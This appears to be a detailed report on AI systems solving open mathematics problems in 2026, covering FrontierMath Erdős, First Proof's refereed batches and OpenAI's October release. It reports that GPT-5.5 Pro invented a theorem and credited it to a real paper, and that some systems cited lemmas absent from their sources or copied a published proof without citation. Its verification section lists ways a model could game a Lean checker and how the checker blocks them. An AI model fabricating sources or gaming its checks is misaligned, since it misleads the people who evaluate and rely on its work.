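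Bloom's objection applies to this figure too, since the 353 statements were just the ones somebody had formalised. Some cover only one part of a problem or a weaker variant of it. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously settled four. Whether it settled a fifth, number 741, depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended. The other two, numbers 12 and 138, are still open because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

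Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means about $300 for each of the 353 statements, the run cost about $12,000 per statement resolved. They report that a much simpler version of the system solved the same nine, but they tried it only on statements the full system had already solved, so its success rate on all 353 is unknown.

### How Bloom chose the 68

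For the new benchmark Bloom picked the open problems that seemed to him the hardest and most interesting, about a tenth of those left. A solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. He estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. One of the 68 is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For n = 5, for example,

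4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

No verifier could confirm this for every n, but a Lean proof could. A model can also earn the point by disproving the conjecture, so a problem isn't impossible just because its conjecture is false.

Bloom calls the choice of problems "a very personal and subjective judgement". It leans towards his own specialities, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. One new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably solve several of them at once. Three other conjectures represent a single problem, finding how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so proving one of the three conjectures would settle the other two. In total, the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, and those problems are not fully independent.

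### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Volunteers had already formalised 50 of the conjectures. Epoch used AI to write the other 18 in Lean, and Bloom reviewed them. An attempt then goes through these steps:

1. The model works in a sealed container with no internet connection. It has Lean, Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dating up to 2022. Only the text of its proof leaves the container, so it gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or of the conjecture.
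2. In a second container, a program called Comparator compiles the proof inside a restricted sandbox. Compiling Lean can run arbitrary code, so Comparator reaches its verdict outside the sandbox, where the submission can't tamper with it.
3. Comparator requires the theorem to be identical to Epoch's copy. This rules out proving an easier statement that looks similar.
4. It makes the same comparison for every definition that the theorem depends on. Otherwise a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivially true.
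5. It accepts only Lean's three standard axioms. A model therefore can't assume the conjecture as an axiom or leave a gap under "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
6. It replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference. This catches proofs that switched off or evaded the checks during compilation.

These steps can't detect a Lean statement that doesn't match what Erdős meant. Epoch AI acknowledges that its 18 statements may contain errors and was seeking further expert review when it released the benchmark. This kind of error had already affected AlphaProof Nexus, which first proved a version of problem 125 that used the wrong kind of density and then had to prove the corrected version.

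The choice of checking program makes a small difference. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran Comparator on 147 solutions that an older checker had accepted for a related benchmark. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two that the older checker had rejected for lack of computing resources, so the total fell to 144.

### Two solutions, or five

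The first five models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and the other four solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. These attempts don't count towards its score, but the table combines them with its scored attempts.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
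|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct subset sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

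A score of 2 out of 68 is 2.9%. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2 percentage points and a 95% interval from −1% to 7%. The formula is unreliable this close to zero, and an exact binomial calculation gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.2%. A model that solved none of the 68 could still have a true success rate of about 4%.

On these scores alone, Astra's lead over any one rival could be luck. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, with no overlap, a given model would have solved both a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while each of the other four models tried both problems once and solved neither.

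The repeats also suggest Astra would score 2 again if Epoch reran the test. All ten of those solutions cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three problems cost more. The wide interval describes how Astra might do on a larger pool of similar problems, but Bloom had already picked the problems he thought best from the site.

### A mistake about prices

Problem 1 would have been a third success if it had not cost too much. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch tracked spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

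Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this by recalculating the cost of every attempt at the true prices and counting only solutions that cost $300 or less. The disproof of problem 1 had cost $405, so they excluded it. Failed attempts needed no correction, because a model that failed with a larger budget would also have failed with a smaller one.

The correction is imperfect because Astra's running total of its spending showed about $160 when it had actually spent $300. If the display had shown that the budget was nearly gone, Astra might have worked faster and finished in time, or given up on a slow approach earlier.

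The episode also shows that a dollar limit makes the score depend on the model's price as well as its ability. If OpenAI had priced Astra 26% lower, the same disproof would have cost $300, and the score would have risen from 2 to 3 with no change in the model. Falling prices can raise future scores in the same way. A dollar limit is still useful to anyone who wants to know what a solution costs, which a token limit wouldn't show.

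### Ten thousand dollars or forty-four thousand

At $300 per attempt, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. Across all attempts, Epoch spent over $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each. The successful attempts were cheap in both cases. The two in the main run cost $465 together, and nearly all the rest of the money went to failed attempts.

The second figure is higher partly because the later attempts went mostly to problems that Astra had already failed. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved. The pricing mistake hides how steeply the cost per solved problem rose. At true prices, the main run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems, including problem 1, at about $12,000 each. The remaining $180,000 or more solved only two more, problems 548 and 571, at roughly $90,000 each.

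None of these figures is a reliable estimate of what the next solution will cost. With only two successes, the interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 10.2%, which corresponds to a cost of $3,000 to about $80,000 per solution.

### The disproof of problem 1

Problem 1 concerns how small the largest number N can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} meet this condition with N = 8, and {3, 5, 6, 7} lowers N to 7.

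Simple counting sets a limit. The set has 2ⁿ subsets, and each sum lies between 0 and nN, so the sums can all differ only if

nN + 1 ≥ 2ⁿ

which makes N at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser raised this limit to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. From the other side, powers of two give N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 reached 0.22002 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

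Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets in which N is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. If two different subsets have equal sums, subtracting one sum from the other gives a combination of the members, with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, that equals zero. For {1, 2, 3} the combination is 1 + 2 − 3. The task is to find small numbers that allow no such combination, and Astra did it with linear algebra. It constructed a sequence of n × n matrices of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero as n grows. Special properties of the matrices make it possible to build the required sets from them.

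The proof doesn't show how large n must be for N to drop below a particular fraction, though Bloom thinks a little more work would supply this. Comparator's verdict settled a 95-year-old question, but someone still had to work out what the proof meant. Bloom has since recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he finds more natural.

The five solutions differ a good deal in depth. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, on how many edges a graph needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. Astra proved it with a short calculation that counts orderings of the graph's points, and mathematicians had apparently missed this calculation for six decades. Bloom had warned that some of the 68 problems might have simple solutions, since he could judge only how hard they looked. He thinks the proof of problem 571 is the hardest of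 the five, and that people will need some time to see how it relates to earlier work.

### What the score leaves out

A model has to find a proof and write it in Lean, and the score doesn't show which step it failed at. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib did not contain. A model that had the same idea during a $300 attempt might well run out of money while proving that theorem in Lean. Lean can also fail for technical reasons. In *h1* (2026), which reran several of DeepMind's statements with another system, every attempt at problem 125 ran into Lean timeouts.

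Astra's successes fit this pattern. The arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and the one for 548 is short. Elementary proofs may be the easiest to find, but they also rely least on Mathlib. The 3% is therefore better read as a minimum for what Astra could discover at this price.

The test also gives no credit for partial progress, such as showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, which mathematicians would often accept as a final answer. The collection follows Erdős's interests, so it leaves out whole fields. Bloom told Physics World that he knew of no interesting AI result in category theory, an abstract field far from most of Erdős's problems.

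As in the original FrontierMath, people choose the questions in this benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt on this point, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should state is often much harder than proving them. The benchmark tests some of this ability, because a model has to find its own lemmas on the way to a proof.

### Easier conjectures from the same format

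OEIS Open, which Epoch released in August 2026, uses Lean in much the same way and produced far higher scores. Its 492 conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns. DeepMind had asked Gemini to select problems that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automatic proof. About 37% come from one prolific proposer, Zhi-Wei Sun, and for 47% the sequence's entry in the encyclopedia lists no literature.

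| | DeepMind's Erdős run | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 353 | 492 | 68 |
| Selection | Whatever volunteers had formalised | Gemini, avoiding famous problems | Bloom, seeking the hardest and most interesting |
| Limit per attempt | 3,000 rounds | $50 | $300 and 72 hours |
| Best system | AlphaProof Nexus | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Resolved | 9 (2.5%) | 147 (30%) | 2 (3%) |

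Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 OEIS conjectures with a budget of $200 each, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 each. Both sets consist of open problems and require Lean proofs, so most of the difference must come from how people and models chose the problems. Likewise, the September problems were much harder than the May ones, so the scores of 2.5% in May and 3% in September don't show that AI made no progress over the summer.

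Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by about ten percentage points, with no plateau by $200. Access to the literature made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate harness. With simple tools, Opus 4.8 resolved more than three times as many conjectures as DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved 44. Opus was about three months newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the simpler harness can't be the only reason for the gap.

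Opus spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the cost per solution was closer to $130. Astra needed roughly 80 times as much on Bloom's problems.

### Seventeen solved by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark. Astra solved five of them in Epoch's own attempts. Solutions to many of the 17 appeared in a single release on 6 October, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model".

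A quarter of the list, 17 of 68 problems, had therefore been solved within two months. This isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the page counts any solution by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost. Some of the increase probably reflects a stronger model and some of it larger budgets, since Astra went from two problems to five when Epoch spent more. The list does help in judging OpenAI's release. Bloom chose the problems as significant before anyone had solved them, so he couldn't have picked them to make the results look better.

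The solutions will make later scores harder to compare. Every model Epoch had tested by 29 October had a training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, so none could have learned a solution. For newer models, Epoch can drop the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would leave 51 problems, none of which the five September models solved in the official run. Astra's two successes would no longer count, so its measured lead over the other four would disappear.

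## First Proof: unpublished research problems graded by referees

Nobody had solved the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős when Epoch AI released it, so a failure there may show only that a problem is extremely hard. First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. AI systems write complete proofs without human help, and specialists referee the anonymised proofs much as they would a journal article. The project released three batches of ten problems in 2026. The best system solved six in June and nine in October, but the two sets were different.

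### Solved but not yet published

In February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set out a test of AI on ten unpublished research questions. Each question had come up in an author's own research, and that author had a proof of roughly five pages that had never appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem.

First Proof's problems have short proofs that nobody has posted, so a model can't have memorised them. Because people have already found these proofs, failing to solve a problem is evidence of a weakness in the system. Referees read the whole argument, so a lucky guess gets no credit.

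The method takes a lot of expert time. In June, 30 specialists met for two days to grade 39 solutions, which Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, called "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Suitable questions are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician meets only a few a year, and a question can't be reused once it is published. Like FrontierMath, First Proof doesn't test whether AI can choose a question or develop the concepts needed to state it, and the organisers have no concrete proposal for testing those abilities.

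### February: ten questions and no marks

The first batch has no official score. The organisers published the questions, kept the answers encrypted until 13 February and let anyone try any system for about a week. They didn't grade the submissions or check how much people had helped. In their own trials beforehand, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt.

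Participants reported their own results under their own rules. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, counted two problems as "AI-solved" while the proofs were still under audit. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done. Howlett writes that companies' internal systems vastly outperformed their public models in February. That may be right, but nobody tested the two under the same conditions.

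### June: the organisers run the test

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter procedure:

1. Contributors submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and an outside expert checked each proof. Contributors also put the main idea and the difficulty on record in advance.
2. They tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, under terms that barred the companies from keeping the data. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
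3. The organisers ran four systems themselves, on rented machines. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. Only systems that used publicly available models could enter.
4. The organisers gave the submissions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned two or three referees to each.

Referees chose between "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. An error was minor only if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

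The entrants were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem, and three university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and UCLA's Moonshot mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

| Problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
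| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the original version | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Discrete probability | No estimate | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
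| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No estimate | 3 of 4 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Two mathematicians worked on Problem 6 for months, and GPT-5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4 took its contributor far less time, but no system made substantial progress on it. GPT-5.5 Pro based its attempted proof on a theorem almost identical to the problem, which it had invented and attributed to one of the contributor's papers.

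A close precedent in the literature helped the systems more. Problem 2 is a variant of Richard Schwartz's published theorem on paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil did more than adapt an existing proof. Its proof took a different route from the contributors', established a stronger intermediate result and received the top grade from all three referees.

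Software failures partly explain two of the scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Momus passed only one problem, but timeouts corrupted at least four of its calls. Momus also relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed all ten problems in the preliminary trials, whereas contributors had not been able to try GPT-5.5 Pro.

### A pass without a complete answer

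Problem 3 shows how much a verdict can depend on the referees' judgement. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight gets its own coin toss, which lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights are, the weights on heads have a chance of at least p of adding up to p or more.

With two weights of 1/2 and p = 0.6, both coins have to land heads. The chance of that is 0.36, so 0.6 is not one of the values. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins have to land heads, and the chance is

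3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which rules out 0.4 as well.

The contributors didn't have the full answer either. They had proved that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also showed that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It missed the contributors' main idea, a link to a well-known conjecture, but the three referees judged its work correct and new and recommended minor revisions. The referees rejected the UCLA and GPT-5.5 Pro solutions, which relied on lemmas that did not appear in the cited sources.

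The referees gave ProofCouncil credit for a correct but incomplete result that the contributors had not foreseen, which they could not have done by grading against an answer key. A stricter panel might have failed the result for not answering the question, which would have reduced ProofCouncil's total from six to five.

### Correct proofs with missing credits

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 did not cite Schwartz's paper, though it followed the paper line by line in places and used his labels for geometric objects. The UCLA solution cited two older papers on the subject but not his, an omission one referee called "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a paper from a human author would have been flagged for plagiarism. Both solutions passed, because under the rules a correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions for poor citations or writing.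 UCLA's solution to Problem 7 also passed, although the referees agreed that it was not fit to publish.

Referees also often complained that the systems explained routine steps at length and hurried past the hard ones. A non-specialist could easily miss the resulting gap in the proof. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at Problem 5 failed because it cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" and used it as if it held everywhere.

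Referees scored the third batch separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. In June, referees had found citation faults in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. Citation seems to have improved, although the criteria changed. Exposition remained weak. ProofCouncil solved nine problems in October, but a third of its answers got a negative average score for their writing.

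Missing citations also make it harder to judge originality. Keeping the solution private stops a model from copying it, but the model can still take most of the method from a published paper on a similar problem. If it doesn't cite that paper, only a referee who knows the literature will notice.

### October: five systems and negative marks

The organisers ran the third batch from 2 to 5 October and raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals for all five systems.

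| Batch | System | Main model | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6, one blank | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | – | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | – | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | not given |
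| October | Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | not given |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

First Proof credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, but this counts June's blank on Problem 6 as a success. The organisers considered a success there plausible because GPT-5.5 Pro solved the problem alone. Counting only the verdicts actually given, ProofCouncil went from six correct answers to nine.

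In June, a system gained nothing by admitting that it was stuck. ProofCouncil made some real progress on Problem 4 and stated clearly that it had not proved the result, and it received the same rejection as GPT-5.5 Pro's invented theorem. In October the referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got zero. An average of 0.5 or more counted as solved. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a chance q of being right can expect

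q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points, so it should submit only if q is above one half.

Siege withheld five answers and got three of its five submissions right, a success rate of 60%, compared with 70% for Astra and 90% for ProofCouncil, which both answered every problem. Withholding answers may have avoided some negative marks, but it didn't make Siege's submissions more reliable than those of the other two systems. In the headline totals, a blank is no better than a wrong proof, because both fall below 0.5.

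### Lower bills, but a wider price gap

ProofCouncil's cost per solved problem fell from $531 to $210 between June and October, and the cost for OpenAI's single-model entries fell from about $23 to $5. The OpenAI figures are for different kinds of product, a "Pro" model in June and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra in October.

The ProofCouncil harness cost 27 times as much as a single model in June (GPT-5.5 Pro) and 52 times as much in October (Astra). Its two additional solutions in October cost an average of $926 each. First Proof warns that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

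Much of the money goes on failures, because a harness keeps trying when it is stuck. In June, ProofCouncil spent between $36 and $86 on each of four problems it solved, and $951 on Problem 4. Its three rejected or heavily flawed solutions accounted for 61% of its bill. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, notes that the system had not been optimised for cost.

A harness doesn't guarantee a better result either. MerLean used Astra and solved four problems, three fewer than Astra did with a single prompt.

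### The open-weight entrant

Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, so it solved none of the problems, while Astra solved seven. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good and had solved seven problems between them, Astra would have solved all seven less than once in 500 times.

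The size of the gap is less certain. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put Kimi K3, released in summer 2026, at least half a year behind on this kind of work. In May, Epoch AI measured a gap of about four months across general benchmarks. But nobody ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the October problems, and a score of zero doesn't show how far below the test's range a system is. A bad harness could also have held Kimi K3 back. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

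### How much ten problems can show

For nine correct answers out of ten, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from 55% to nearly 100%, and for seven it runs from 35% to 93%. If GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra were equally good and the two batches equally hard, Astra would still solve at least two more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro about a quarter of the time.

ProofCouncil's lead over Astra in October is no stronger as evidence of greater ability, even though both attempted the same problems. ProofCouncil solved three that Astra missed, and Astra solved the only one that ProofCouncil missed. If each system were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these four problems, ProofCouncil would solve at least three of them 31% of the time.

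The batches may also have differed in difficulty. The limit on human proofs rose from eight pages to 12, which suggests harder problems in October, but a long proof can be routine. Running newer systems on the June problems would separate differences in difficulty from improvements in the systems, and Jiang and colleagues did nearly this in September. Their harness, Ansatz, used GPT-5.6 Sol without web access and fully solved eight of the June problems in its first run, then a ninth when they gave it more time. The best system in June had passed six. This suggests that systems improved over the summer.

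However, an AI verifier accepted those proofs, and no referee has graded them. In a related experiment by the same team, AI agents reviewing their own work rejected three of 831 claims. A separate AI verifier rejected 20 of a selected 206 claims that the agents had accepted. Even a separate verifier may be more lenient than First Proof's specialists.

The referees mostly agreed. Jiang and colleagues tabulate their recommendations, which split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 June submissions, UCLA's answer to Problem 7. This is strong agreement, although the referees could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements were not fully independent. Howlett attributes the uncertainty in the June totals to answers near a "somewhat murky" pass mark. Disagreement between referees contributed little to it. Problem 3's partial answer and Problem 6's server errors could each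 have changed ProofCouncil's total by one.

### From "humans won" to nine out of ten

In June, Nature reported that the models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". Husain (2026) concluded in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that "the humans are still winning". Four months later, every problem in the new batch had a correct solution from at least one AI system.

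The June result does not show how the systems compare with mathematicians, because no mathematician took the test. The contributors chose problems from their own specialities that they had already worked on, in some cases for months, while each system had a day for all ten. A specialist in matroids would probably have struggled with the problem on stochastic equations. For a fair comparison, mathematicians would have to attempt ten unfamiliar problems in the same 24 hours.

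The rule that only public models could enter also kept out the strongest AI systems. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. Williams told Howlett that a public service should test what the public can use. That is a good reason, but First Proof's scores therefore lag behind what the laboratories can do. An internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, before the test began in June.

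By October the best harness was close to saturating the test, though single models were not yet, and the five systems' scores still differed widely. Because each batch has new problems, the organisers can raise the difficulty, which they couldn't do with a fixed benchmark. But if they make each batch harder as the models improve, scores could stay steady even when progress is rapid. Having the new systems attempt a few problems from earlier batches would help detect that progress, as long as those systems had not trained on the published solutions.

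## Results announced outside any benchmark

The organisers of First Proof excluded AI laboratories' unreleased internal models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one such model on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. No outsider had chosen the problems or set the rules, so the release has no score. But OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which is enough to estimate a rough success rate.

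### One prompt and about three hours

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Dent, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very loosely convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. By comparison, a session in FrontierMath's standard harness ends at one million tokens.

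The most famous result in the release concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros still in question have real part 1/2, the centre line of a strip that runs from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. A 199-page paper in the release proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry clears a quarter of the strip. The result is poor evidence of what one prompt can achieve, because OpenAI did not obtain it through its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

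By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The rest presumably involve some other kind of progress.

| | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

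The last row overlaps with the others.

In *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026), Grossman cites Retraction Watch's report that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level. But a count made after one day includes only the mistakes that people found quickly. FrontierMath's reported error rate rose from 5% to 42% after Epoch AI checked every problem.

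Some of the October results also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. A 62-page proof in the release settles the same question for fractions, but it relies on two of the other new results. Nobody had confirmed those two when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, and an error in either would leave a gap in the proof.

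### Why 9% and 45% may not conflict

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two figures could describe the same model. Suppose that it solves 45% of problems of one kind, for which known methods nearly suffice, and 5% of all others. On a list that contains only the first kind it scores 45%. If the first kind makes up a tenth of a longer list, the score is

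0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 5% = 9%.

The number of attempts, the computing budget and the definition of "solved" could also differ between the two announcements. The choice of problems alone can greatly affect results. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 44% on a sample of OEIS Open and zero on FrontierMath Erdős.

The apparent proofs include prominent problems as well as obscure ones. Leech and colleagues found 90 of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) among them. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on 18% of them, compared with 282 of the other 3,500, or 8%. If OpenAI tried fewer, the gap is larger.

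This suggests that famous problems were at least not harder for the model, but the ranking has weaknesses. Language models produced the ranking by comparing pairs of problems, and ProofAtlas warns that it is not an expert consensus. The list also gives separate entries to some problems that are special cases of others, so one proof can count several times. OpenAI may also have spent more on famous problems, as it evidently did on the zeta function.

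### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The October release was the largest of a series of announcements in 2026:

- In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI made the discovery while evaluating the model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.
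- In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared. The conjecture offered a simple test for whether a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine credits Levent Alpöge, who used one of Anthropic's models.
- At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.
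- On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time.
- On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponentially growing time. Anthropic posted its own refutation, by an internal Claude model.
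- On 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines.
- On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI followed with another. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, notes that computer scientists had treated this question since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which for two rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, is easy to compute even for huge matrices, but the proofs show that the permanent is not.

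Internal models produced at least five of these seven results. Epoch AI calls results such as the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. One success is enough to establish that, but it does not show how often a model succeeds, at what cost or with how much help.

### Failures, cost, guidance and contamination

A benchmark's rules normally set the number of problems and the budget, limit human help, and are meant to keep the solutions out of the training data. When a company announces a result outside a benchmark, readers have to rely on its account of all four. OpenAI disclosed more in October than in August. In between, it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish such results.

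| | Ten results, August | Navier–Stokes, September | 372 results, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | Not disclosed | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Cost | Under $2,000 per solved problem | About $2.7 million, by Binder's estimate | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result |
| Human guidance | Prompts not published | Mathematicians directed 10,000 agents | Mostly one prompt, with ten prompts published |

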